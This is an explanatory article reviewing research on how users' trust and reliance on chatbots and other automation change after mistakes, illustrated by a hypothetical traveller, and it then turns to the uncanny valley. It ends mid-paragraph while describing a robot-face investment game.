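# Sudden Loss of Trust in Conversational AI After a Mistake

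## What do trust, reliance and a sudden loss of trust mean here?

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. A common belief is that people who have come to trust a chatbot stop trusting it after one mistake that breaks their expectations. This belief is older than chatbots and comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automation. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) give a typical version in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, where people begin by assuming that machines are perfect and lose that blind faith after an error, although the machine can regain some trust by performing better.

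A hypothetical traveller has used a chatbot for two months. She has accepted forty good answers from it, on visas, packing lists and emails to hotels. Then she asks about the train from Vienna to Graz, and the chatbot advises her to bring seasickness tablets for the crossing, though both cities are inland. She closes the window and goes back to a search engine.

The traveller is invented, but real users describe similar reactions. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people in German-speaking countries in the winter of 2024–25 about hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. One respondent had "switched back to normal 'googling'". Another had become "a bit suspicious" but added, "I still don't use ChatGPT any less". Of those surveyed, 49% reported no change in their trust, 20% a minor fall and 31% a significant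 loss, so the traveller's reaction is a minority one, at least in that survey. The second respondent reported less trust but no less use, so trust and use must be different things.

### Trust and reliance

Trust here means a person's expectation that a system will serve them well when they stand to lose something if it does not. If the traveller asks for a limerick about Graz, she needs no trust because she has nothing at stake. This definition is close to the one in Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which most later work on the subject builds on. Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the vulnerable position itself. Lee and See put these in sequence: beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Trust is the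 attitude, and reliance is what the person then does, whether that is accepting the system's output, checking it, overriding it or abandoning the system.

Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because other factors also affect whether people act on their trust. Lee and See mention lack of time, the effort of engaging the system, and people's confidence in their own skill.

So trust can fall while reliance stays the same. Suppose the traveller's train leaves in an hour and nobody else is awake to ask. She may think far less of the chatbot and use it anyway. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, describes a student who called AI "terrible at math" but saw no other option when stuck at 2 AM. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), undergraduates discussed reasoning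 questions with an assistant running on GPT-4.5 and were told the correct answer after each conversation. For 37 of the students, the assistant argued for the wrong answer four times in a row. It still persuaded 61% of them on a fifth question, which they had felt unsure about from the start. Yet in a survey afterwards, this group rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among students whose assistant had been right all four times.

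Reliance can also drop while trust stays the same. The traveller might trust the chatbot as much as ever but stop using it because her employer blocks the site, or because after two months she knows the visa rules herself. Similarly, in the student interviews, students who trusted their teaching assistants' knowledge avoided asking them questions because they were afraid of seeming incompetent or being a bother.

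Checking is the hardest behaviour to interpret. A user who begins to look up every answer may have lost trust, or may have moved on to questions where an error would have serious consequences. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) treats checking as a routine that need not express distrust, and suggests that recent, salient errors shape reliance more than stable attitudes do. Anyone watching the traveller close the window can see that her reliance has fallen, but they would have to ask her whether her trust has too.

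### What would the right amount of trust be?

Reliance is appropriate when a person judges outputs case by case, accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. When the traveller leaves, she rightly rejects the sea crossing, but she also rejects the next forty answers before seeing them, and most of those would probably have been good. She had accepted all forty earlier answers, and all of them happened to be right, so they don't show whether she would have caught a wrong one.

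The corresponding standard for trust is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and Lee and See call trust below it distrust. They also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. If a chatbot gets 98% of emails right and 60% of timetables, and the traveller trusts it about equally on both, her resolution is poor even if her trust is well calibrated on average. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system and to its capability at a particular moment. Together, these standards imply that trust should match the system's capability on each task and at each moment.

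By this standard, the main problem with the traveller's reaction is that her trust fell for every task. A mistake about trains is evidence that the chatbot is unreliable on geography, but rather weak evidence that it is unreliable with emails. Operators of automated plant seem able to make this kind of distinction. Lee and See report experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. But those controllers were separate and had different jobs, whereas a chatbot handles visas, trains and emails through a single text box, and nothing on the screen shows the limits of its competence.

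What people call trust can also vary with the stakes. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents claimed to trust ChatGPT's information "100%" where an error was acceptable and "more like 70-80%" where it had to be correct. On the definitions above, this mostly describes reliance, since the chatbot is no more accurate when errors are harmless, but its answers are less worth checking.

### Four claims in the word "sudden"

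A "sudden" or "nonlinear" loss of trust can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is easy to confuse with evidence for another. All four concern how a user responds to a slip, which is a single mistake by the system that the user notices.

**The loss is large relative to the evidence.** The traveller's record went from 40 good answers out of 40 to 40 out of 41. Someone who went only by that tally would now expect about 98% of answers to be good. If she expects only half of them to be good, her loss of trust is large in this sense. To show this, a researcher needs her expectation before and after the slip, plus a defensible estimate of how much the slip should have changed it. That estimate is difficult to make because a tally counts all errors equally. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results hurt operators' trust more than a large but constant error. This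 is not obviously irrational, since an operator can learn to work around a constant error.

**The loss happens in one step.** This condition concerns timing, so a small loss can meet it as well as a large one. Testing it requires repeated ratings from the same person, with the fall concentrated between two consecutive ratings. Group averages can hide this pattern, because if ten users each lose all their trust at once, but at different moments, the average falls gradually. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, collected such ratings from 40 people in a driving simulator, eight times per drive. On one drive the automation twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by roughly a third between the rating before a failure and the rating after it. In the older studies of industrial automation that Lee and See review, the largest drop also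 came at once, but the rest of the loss came over time. Some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents described a slow decline. The traveller's departure tells us little about whether her loss was sudden, because she would close the window in a single step whether her belief had changed at once or had been declining towards a threshold for weeks. Distinguishing these cases properly requires formal models of updating.

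**Losses outweigh equal gains.** The test is whether an unexpected failure changes trust more than an unexpected success that carries the same amount of information. Lee and See found some support for this, in that people's trust in automation tends to reflect its worst behaviour. But a fair comparison would have to start from moderate trust. A user who starts near the top of the scale has almost no room to rise, so her losses will look bigger than her gains even if she weighs good and bad news equally. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on their chatbots did tend to be high from the first conversations and to fall with evidence of inaccuracy.

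**Lost trust is harder to regain than it was to keep.** A researcher could test this by lowering a system's accuracy until a user stops relying on it, then raising it again. If she stops when accuracy drops below 80% and starts again only at 95%, she needed better performance to resume relying on the system than to continue. This is called hysteresis. Slow recovery alone doesn't show it. In the driving simulator, trust took longer to rebuild than to fall, but it recovered fully once the automation drove reliably again, while drivers' monitoring of the road rose and fell equally quickly.

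Those drivers also still had the automation available for the rest of the journey, whereas the traveller has stopped using the chatbot. Lee and See suspect that trust in some automatic controllers fails to recover fully partly because operators who have switched to manual control no longer see the automation working. Similarly, even if the chatbot improved a great deal, the traveller wouldn't be using it and so wouldn't see the improvement.

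### Mistakes that nobody notices

Most of these ideas come from research on machines that do a narrow job and fail visibly, as when a car swerves. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue that this research applies only partly to chatbots. Chatbots behave in open-ended ways, and many adapt to the user through memory, so a person at interaction 500 faces a different system from the one at interaction 10. Companies also design many of them to foster trust. The open-endedness matters most here because someone who asks for a summary of a report she has not read, or for advice on a quarrel with her sister, has nothing obvious to compare the answer with.

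*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators were worse at recognising chatbot errors when the answers were more plausible and better written. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), Friedman, Wang and colleagues asked 24 professionals to judge explanations that GPT-5 had written for critical-thinking problems. In seven of the fifteen, the researchers left the reasoning intact but planted a false conclusion that did not follow from it. The estimated chance of judging a faulty answer correctly was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones, compared with 71% to 81% for sound answers. The sample is small and the estimates are imprecise, but the participants clearly missed many of the errors.

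An error can change a user's trust only if she notices it, so the error rate she sees is the actual rate multiplied by her chance of noticing. If a chatbot is wrong once in 20 answers and she catches a quarter of the errors, she sees one error in 80 answers and will think the system makes about a quarter as many errors as it does. Lee and See point out that people may also monitor automation less when they trust it highly, which allows trust to keep growing despite occasional faults. The traveller noticed the sea crossing because it was absurd. She would have missed a wrong museum closing time among the forty "good" answers, at least until she got to the museum.

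Jones and colleagues' experiments show how much reliance depends on whether people can see an assistant's mistakes. With feedback on the correct answers, participants sided with a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and with a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. These participants mostly had no way of knowing about the wrong assistant's mistakes, so siding with it did not mean they forgave them. Unseen errors can even make people more confident. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to mostly wrong advice almost stopped saying they didn't know and reported higher confidence.

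People can also learn about an AI's mistakes late, and from an outside source. Some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents had never heard of hallucinations and apparently lost trust while filling in the survey, when they saw its example. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" was now a source of unease, although no new mistake had occurred in that person's own use.

Records of real conversations suggest that users usually do not object openly, though these records are less informative than their size implies. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. When users were responding to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of their replies questioned or disputed it. That figure covers both right and wrong answers and leaves out users who never wrote back. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible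 Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied failures specifically, using an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that had gone wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Among those with more than one user message, the share was 50%. They also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts and found far fewer failures, most of them still "invisible". No user saw those newer answers, so we cannot infer from them how often people today would notice a failure.

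"Invisible" means only that the transcript shows no reaction to the failure. The most common pattern among these failures was a conversation that stopped. Some of those users presumably left satisfied with a wrong answer. Others may have noticed the mistake and gone elsewhere without typing anything, as the traveller did. Her loss of trust would appear in such data as an invisible failure.

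## How much trust does a single mistake cost?

The popular claim that one mistake destroys trust greatly overstates most of the losses measured in experiments. If it were true, people who had watched a system work well would rate it near the bottom of the scale after its first failure. Researchers have rarely tested this directly. The best-known experiments showed people a series of errors, and most experiments with a single error asked about trust only once, at the end. The studies also mostly used forecasting models, simulated assistants or robots rather than chatbots built on language models, but they still give a fair idea of how large the losses are.

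### Giving up on a better forecaster

Much of the support for the claim comes from research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three of them, participants played a university admissions officer and predicted real business students' class percentiles. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same data. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The human was the participant in four studies and an earlier participant in the fifth.

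Four of the studies varied what people saw before they chose. One group saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, one made their own forecasts and saw the results, one did both, and one did neither. In all four studies, people who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often, even though it was clearly better. The human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the airline passengers. Of the 741 people across the five studies who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even they tended to choose it less often than people who had never seen its forecasts, though in the smaller airline study that difference was not significant. Seeing humans make larger errors did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose the human.

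The size of the effect varied between studies. The test statistics imply that seeing both sets of forecasts cut the share of participants choosing the model by roughly 40 percentage points in the first admissions study, but by only about 15 in the larger airline study. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger study partly because some similar earlier ones had given weaker results. Among its participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 55% chose the model after seeing it err, compared with 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts.

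These participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts before choosing, and most of the forecasts were wrong to some degree, so none of the participants was reacting to a single mistake. The admissions model missed the true percentile by about 23 points on average.

People still overestimated the model's accuracy after seeing its forecasts. In the first study, those who had not seen the forecasts guessed that about 47% of them would land within five percentiles of the truth, while those who had seen only the model's forecasts guessed 28%. The real figure was about 18%. Confidence in the model was 0.2 to 0.5 points lower on a five-point scale, depending on the study.

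A modest fall in confidence led so many people to drop the model partly because they had to choose between it and a human forecaster. People who had watched the model were about equally confident in it and in the human, and when confidence was equal, most chose the human. A small loss of trust was therefore enough to change many people's choice. A chatbot user with a search engine open in another tab may be in a similar position. However, the researchers collected the confidence ratings after the choice, so some participants may have adjusted their ratings to justify it.

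### One confident error, or several

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, address this question more directly because they varied the number of mistakes. Their participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and the AI's confidence as a percentage. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. For each question, participants judged whether the AI was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the outcome.

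Of the ordinary answers, 70% were right, and the stated confidence was a good guide to which ones. It ranged from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. After ten ordinary answers, the researchers inserted one, three, five, seven or nine confidently wrong answers, with a stated confidence of 70% or more. The remaining answers were ordinary again. A control group saw only ordinary answers.

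| Confidently wrong answers | Change in bets | Average bet after answer 40 | Judgements correct, up to answer 40 | Judgements correct, after answer 40 | Earnings from answer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | −0.5¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
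| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

The change in bets compares each person's bets before and after the inserted answers.

One confidently wrong answer lowered bets by half a cent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.24). Five lowered them by 1.4 cents, and bets were still lower in the last third of the game. Seven or nine errors did not lower bets further, but earnings kept falling as errors increased. After nine errors, participants earned 43% less than the control group. They bet about as much as people who had seen five errors but lost more of their bets, because they had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This ability partly recovered later in the game.

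These bets measure something narrower than trust in the AI. Participants bet on their own judgement, so they could stake 10 cents on an answer being wrong. A low bet suggests that they no longer felt able to tell from the stated confidence whether an answer was right. About three of the first ten answers would already have been wrong, but the inserted error was the first stated with high confidence. Right answers with a stated confidence of 10–40% lowered bets less than confident errors did. They still reduced earnings to 4.2 cents per answer, compared with 5.2 in the control group and 4.0 after five confident errors.

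In a further experiment, the game mixed trivia with maths, and the AI made confident errors in only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other. More than half of the loss spread to questions on which the AI had made no such errors, much as the traveller's distrust spread from trains to emails. The average session took under seven minutes, so even losses that persisted to the end of the game were observed for only a few minutes.

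### How bad the mistake is

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of a single error in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. In September 2024 they showed 364 people 14 images each, with labels from a simulated classifier. Half of the participants imagined that they were military operators looking for threats, and the rest imagined that they were moderating social media for teenagers. After each image they learned the correct label. Most participants saw exactly one error, always a false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. A control group saw none. A separate group of 117 people had already sorted the candidate errors into severe and mild.

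Mild errors did not measurably lower trust. Average trust after a mild error was between 3.24 and 3.30 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.26 in the matching group that saw no error. Severe errors did lower trust. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Average trust was 2.98 when the severe error came first, 3.05 when it came at a random point and 2.72 when it came last, compared with 3.40 without an error.

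The two comparison figures, 3.26 and 3.40, come from people who saw no errors, so the difference between them is probably chance. It gives a rough sense of how much these averages can vary by chance. Each of the 16 combinations of setting, severity and timing had only about 23 people.

The small group sizes matter most when comparing the two settings. A severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error in the military setting, which was statistically significant, and by 0.55 points in the social media setting, which was not. The difference between these two drops is small for groups of this size, and a test of whether severity and timing worked differently in the two settings found no sign that they did (p = 0.58), so the results don't show that a single error lowers trust only when the stakes are high. The experiment gives decent evidence that severe errors lower trust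 more than mild ones, but little evidence about whether the setting changes that.

Severity also affected trust in a physical robot. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each assembled six puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed during the second, fourth and sixth. It either froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or didn't fully close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding a piece. Participants considered the freeze much less severe than the other two failures, and they trusted the robot more after the freeze than after the others. They also trusted it more after the two severe failures if it acknowledged them.

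A failure also reduced trust more when it followed a mild failure than when it followed a severe one. Tabatabaei and colleagues conclude that a severe failure is especially damaging after a mild one, because the mild one has led people to expect a fairly stable robot. Their data do not clearly support this more specific claim, because the effect of a severe failure did not depend significantly on what came before (p = 0.19). Trust also did not differ significantly between robots that repeated one kind of failure and robots that failed in a different way each time.

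An experiment with a bank's chatbot suggests that the difference between an important task and a severe mistake matters. In *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot*, Følstad, Law and van As (2024) asked 257 people in the UK to complete three tasks with a chatbot for an invented bank. The chatbot matched each message to a list of known requests and gave prepared replies, so it was not a language model. Some participants had critical tasks, such as reporting an unknown transaction, while others had routine ones, such as scheduling automatic payments. The chatbot failed in one of the tasks or in none. When it failed, it misunderstood the request, asked the user to rephrase it, and finally said that it could not help.

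Breakdowns lowered trust, but the importance of the task made no difference to trust at the end. One plausible reason is that the chatbot never gave false information. A customer with a suspicious transaction got no help but could ask someone else, and would have been much worse off if the chatbot had confidently called the transaction harmless. It may also matter that the bank was fictional and nobody had money in it.

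### When the mistake happens

In Freel and colleagues' experiment, the severe error reduced trust most when it came last, and Følstad and colleagues likewise found lower overall trust when breakdowns came later. People may weigh recent mistakes more heavily, or they may lose the same amount of trust whenever a mistake occurs, then regain trust as the system keeps working. People who saw the classifier's error on the first image had 13 correct labels in which to regain trust before rating the classifier, while those who saw the error on the last image had none. Both experiments measured overall trust only at the end, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

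Some of the classifier's users did describe a recovery. One who had seen the error first wrote that the classifier "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Følstad and colleagues also asked participants after each task whether they could depend on the chatbot for that task. These ratings dropped after a breakdown and recovered after the chatbot succeeded at a later task. But each rating concerned a different task, so the recovery might only mean that people judged the tasks separately. For example, a customer can reasonably depend on a chatbot for loan rates even after it has failed to understand a question about payments.

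In a driving simulator, Ebinger and colleagues asked drivers about their trust throughout the drive and made the car swerve early for half of them and late for the rest. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, which was not a significant difference. This favours the second reading, in which late mistakes look worse because people have had no time to recover. With 20 drivers in each group, though, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. All of the drivers had also completed two earlier drives, so even those with an early failure already had some experience with automation.

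Ebinger and colleagues offer a similar explanation for a contradiction in older research. One study, which used a questionnaire after the interaction, found late failures more harmful. Another found early failures more harmful, but it added up changes in trust during the interaction, so it captured the long recovery from an early failure and ended before people had recovered from a late one.

How much trust a chatbot user loses therefore depends partly on when they leave. The traveller closed the window straight after the sea crossing, so she left with her worst impression of the chatbot. If she had stayed for ten more good answers, her trust might have recovered somewhat.

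The first failure may also reduce trust more than later ones do. Trust in the puzzle robot averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the error-free first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure, then stayed at about that level after the second and third failures. But 6.66 is almost the top of the scale, and the researchers had no comparison group that worked with a faultless robot throughout. They also collected no ratings after the third and fifth puzzles, which went smoothly, so trust could have risen after each of those and fallen again at the next failure without the ratings showing it.

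### Trust that holds or rises

Trust does not always fall after a mistake. The mild errors in the image experiment did not change it, and about half of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed reported no change after learning about hallucinations or encountering them. Tabatabaei and colleagues also mention two earlier studies in which trust grew despite continuing errors. In one, people met a small humanoid robot over several sessions in which its error rate stayed constant. In the other, logistics professionals worked with an AI planning system and learned to anticipate its suggestions and adjust them where necessary. Errors may not matter much to people who can predict and correct them.

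In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025), 42 participants watched an industrial robot arm and tried to predict which of six targets it was moving towards. For two thirds of them, a display on the robot showed eyes or arrows pointing at the target. In the second of three blocks, the eyes or arrows twice pointed the wrong way. Surprisingly, trust fell after the first block, which had no errors, then rose after the second and again after the third.

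This does not mean that errors build trust, because trust followed the same course in the group that had no eyes or arrows to mislead them. Most likely people were getting used to the way the arm moved. Of the 28 people who had eyes or arrows, only 9 noticed that these had misled them, and 20 said they never or only sometimes used them. Studies that report no loss of trust after a failure therefore need to check that participants saw the failure and cared about it.

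### Which mistakes cost the most trust?

The experiments used different scales, so losses of trust are easiest to compare as percentages. The table compares ratings or bets after the mistake with those before it, or with those of people who saw no such mistake.

| System | What people saw | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical forecasting model | 10 or 15 imperfect forecasts | 5–18% |
| Simulated question-answering AI | One confident error | 6% |
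| Simulated question-answering AI | Five confident errors | 18% |
| Simulated image classifier | One mild error | None |
| Simulated image classifier | One severe error, at the end | 20% |
| Puzzle robot | First failure | 15% |
| Driving simulator | Swerves into the next lane | 31–35% |

These percentages are rough because a point on one scale may not mean the same as a point on another, and the 6% may well be due to chance. But none of the averages comes close to a collapse in trust. The largest fall followed a failure that would have been frightening on a real road.

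The average could still have fallen because a minority lost all their trust. If that had happened in the image experiment after a severe final error, and everyone else's trust had stayed the same, about 28% of the group would have had to drop to the bottom of the scale to bring the average down from 3.40 to 2.72. The standard deviation would then have been about 1.2. It was actually 0.65, compared with 0.58 in the group without errors, so it looks as if many people lost a moderate amount of trust, rather than a few losing all of it. The drivers differed more. Their average loss after an early failure was 31%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, so some probably lost hardly any trust and others more than half.

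The severity of the mistake is the best-supported reason for a large loss of trust. It made a clear difference with both the classifier and the robot, and the mild errors show that noticing a mistake is not enough to cause a large loss. Repetition also matters, at least up to about five confident errors. The evidence on stated confidence comes from a single game, where a confident error harmed trust more than a correct answer given with too little confidence. Timing mostly seems to affect how much of the loss researchers measure, and they will measure the most with a rating taken right after a severe mistake.

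Reliance can fall much further than trust if people have an alternative that they consider about as good. In the first admissions study, for example, confidence fell by about half a point, while the share choosing the model fell by roughly 40 percentage points. Reliance can also fall much less than trust. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.5 continued to persuade students after four corrected errors, even though they rated its reliability 39% lower than did students whose assistant had always been right. That gap is larger than any in the table, but the students gave their ratings only at the end, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from the first error.

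## What does the uncanny valley say about trust in a chatbot?

The uncanny valley is a proposed dip in people's liking for things that look or act almost, but not quite, human. The graph of this dip compares different machines by how human each one seems. It does not track a user's response to one machine over time, though a sudden loss of trust would look similar on a graph. The traveller used a single chatbot for two months, so the uncanny valley can explain her reaction only if the chatbot's mistake about a sea crossing to Graz made it seem less human.

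### Mori's curve

Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor in Tokyo, proposed the uncanny valley in a Japanese essay in 1970, and an authorised English translation appeared as *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012). He plotted people's affinity for an object against how human it looks. An industrial robot arm sits near the origin because it hardly looks human and people feel little affinity for it. A toy robot with a face and limbs is halfway up the first hill. A realistic prosthetic hand, with veins and fingerprints, lies near the bottom of the valley, where affinity is negative, and a healthy person stands at the top of the second hill. Mori thought that movement makes the hills higher and the valley deeper. He advised designers to aim for the first hill, because aiming for the second risks ending up in the valley.

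The essay offers examples but no measurements. In Discover's *The Creepy Feeling in the Uncanny Valley*, Karl MacDorman, one of the essay's translators, describes the graph as a kind of heuristic rather than a hypothesis or theory.

Researchers who wanted to measure the curve first had to decide what the vertical axis meant. Mori called it *shinwakan*, an invented word that translators have rendered as familiarity, affinity, comfort level, likability and rapport. *Familiar faces rendered strange* (Chattopadhyay and MacDorman, 2016) explains how the choice affects the results. If the axis shows familiarity, zero means total novelty and negative values are impossible, yet Mori's curve drops below zero. If it shows likability, ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the valley. People dislike villains who are not at all eerie, and they tend to like human traits, so ratings rise with human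 likeness. Many researchers now ask about eeriness directly.

None of these translations means trust. A hotel guest might find a waxy robot receptionist repellent and still expect it to give her the right room key.

### What would show that the valley exists?

Showing that people find one robot eerie does not establish an uncanny valley. Lay, Brace and colleagues (2016), in *Circling Around the Uncanny Valley*, warn that this research can become circular. If an experimenter places a robot in the valley because it is eerie, finding that people consider it eerie proves nothing. Their criteria, as Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025) summarise them in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, require at least five levels between artificial and human, separate ratings of how human each one seems, and a direct measure of eeriness. The results must also depart significantly from a straight line,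 with a dip in the more human half of the scale. Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, would accept three levels. Two levels are too few to show a curve, because any two points lie on a straight line.

One of the most precise uncanny valley curves comes from Mathur, Reichling and colleagues (2020), in *Uncanny but not confusing*. They showed the faces of 122 real robots and 60 people to 358 participants in four countries. Participants rated how human each face looked and, about a week or more later, how pleasant or creepy it would be to deal with. Both scales ran from −100 to 100.

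| Point on the fitted curve | Human likeness | Likability |
|---|---|---|
| First peak | −81 | −18 |
| Bottom of the valley | −24 | −67 |
| Second peak | 93 | 60 |

The dip is large, but Mori placed it in the more human half of the scale, and the most disliked faces still looked slightly more mechanical than human. Even the robots on the first peak were mildly disliked on average. Other studies have found no dip at all. Diel, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *The inversion effect on the cubic humanness-uncanniness relation in humanlike agents*, used moving facial expressions and found an S-shaped slope. Near-human faces can clearly be unpleasant, but the shape of the curve depends on the faces and the questions asked.

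### Why would something almost human be eerie?

Researchers have proposed many explanations, and four of them might carry over from faces to mistakes in a conversation.

The best-supported explanation is perceptual mismatch, which holds that eeriness comes from features that differ in realism, such as computer-drawn eyes in a photographed face. Chattopadhyay and MacDorman tested it with 365 students, using pictures of six people, two animals and four objects, including a car and a washing machine. They blended each photograph with a computer model in steps. In one series, every part became more realistic at the same rate. In the others, one group of features changed before the rest, so a face might combine real eyes with artificial skin. Mixed realism made the people and animals look less familiar and more eerie, but it did not have this effect on the objects. The conversational equivalent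 might be a polished, considerate answer that contains an obvious mistake, such as recommending seasickness tablets for an inland train journey.

Another explanation is that people dislike what they cannot classify as human or machine. Mathur and colleagues tested this by tracking participants' mouse movements as they sorted the faces into "robot" and "human", since a wavering path suggests hesitation. Participants split evenly at a human-likeness score of about 42, but the most disliked faces scored −24, and almost everybody called those robots. Hesitation accounted for an estimated 8% or less of the link between human likeness and liking on the main measures, though these estimates were imprecise. *Understanding the Uncanny* (2017) did find that ambiguous robots and people made participants more uneasy and more likely to cut encounters short, so uncertainty may play some part. It would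 probably not affect the traveller, who has known all along that she is writing to a program.

A broader account is that people who know a pattern well form precise expectations about it, so a small deviation alarms them. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* (2022) fits this account because it found that expertise in a category makes its deviant members seem more uncanny. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021) compared nine classes of theory with ratings from 136 people. Two of them correctly predicted eight of the nine significant effects. One stresses how people process the arrangement of a face's features, and the other how far something departs from what is typical, especially if it looks human. Nearly all adults are experts in conversation, so a strange reply might stand out as a misplaced eye does. But the chatbot's sentence about the crossing was normal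 English, and only a reader who knew where Graz is would find anything wrong with it. Expectancy violations theory, from research on human communication, deals with broken expectations more generally and does not depend on eeriness.

The remaining explanation, from Gray and Wegner's *Feeling robots and human zombies* (2012), connects the valley with the perception that a machine can have experiences. This seems to fit a mistake poorly, since a mistake would more naturally suggest that the chatbot has less of a mind than it seemed to have. A 2020 experiment by Stein and colleagues, described by Alipour and colleagues, is closer to the traveller's case. It showed 134 people an agent with either a human-like body or a text interface, running on either a simple algorithm or a complex AI. The human-like body was notably eerie when a simple algorithm controlled it. A chatbot could become eerie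 in a similar way if a mistake in a long conversation revealed how little lay behind its friendly manner. However, the extra eeriness in the experiment did not significantly reduce people's interest in using the agent again.

### Moore's equation

In 2012 Moore proposed a mathematical model that combines mismatch with categories. Chattopadhyay and MacDorman explain that its reasoning starts from the established finding that people perceive a difference across the boundary between two categories as larger than an equal difference within one category. *A Bayesian Model of the Uncanny Valley Effect* (2015) notes that most research on this effect concerns vowels, where listeners hear sounds as closer to a typical vowel than they are.

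The same distortion would apply to each feature of a robot. Suppose its skin looks entirely human, while its eyes lie close to the boundary between human and machine. The viewer's categories then distort the two features by different amounts. Moore calls this disagreement perceptual tension and subtracts it from familiarity:

affinity = *F* − *k* × *T*

In the equation affinity = *F* − *kT*, *F* is the probability of meeting a thing like the one being viewed, *T* is the tension among its features, and *k* is the viewer's sensitivity to that tension. An ordinary robot has little tension because its features are all clearly mechanical, and a person has little because theirs are all clearly human. Tension is highest in between, where some features are closer than others to the boundary between robot and human. With invented numbers, an android with *F* = 0.5 and *T* = 0.4 would have an affinity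 of −0.3 for a viewer whose *k* is 2 and 0.3 for a viewer whose *k* is 0.5. The equation also resolves the puzzle about *shinwakan*, because subtracting tension from familiarity can give a negative number even though familiarity itself can't be negative.

In a pilot analysis, the original equation failed to predict how eerie people found the pictures, partly because it predicts tension from a half-realistic washing machine, which nobody minds. Chattopadhyay and MacDorman then replaced *F* with participants' own ratings of familiarity, and the predictions closely matched how eerie people found human faces. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the same participants rated both familiarity and eeriness, and someone who finds a face eerie will probably call it unfamiliar too.

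The equation has no term for past experience. Applying it to the traveller would mean treating the chatbot's forty sensible answers and one absurd answer as features of a single object, with the tension arising between them. That is a reasonable way to extend the model, but it would estimate how she feels about the chatbot, not how likely she thinks the next answer is to be right.

### Do people trust eerie machines less?

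The strongest evidence that trust follows the uncanny valley curve comes from an investment game in Mathur and Reichling's *Navigating a social world with robot partners* (2016). They collected photographs of 80 real robot faces, ranging from plainly mechanical to almost indistinguishable from people. For each face, a player decided how much of a fixed sum of imaginary money to send to the robot. The experimenters would triple that amount, and the robot would choose how much to return. A player who sent $30 would gain only if the robot returned more than $30 of the resulting $90. The experimenters told players that they could earn a real bonus by doing well.

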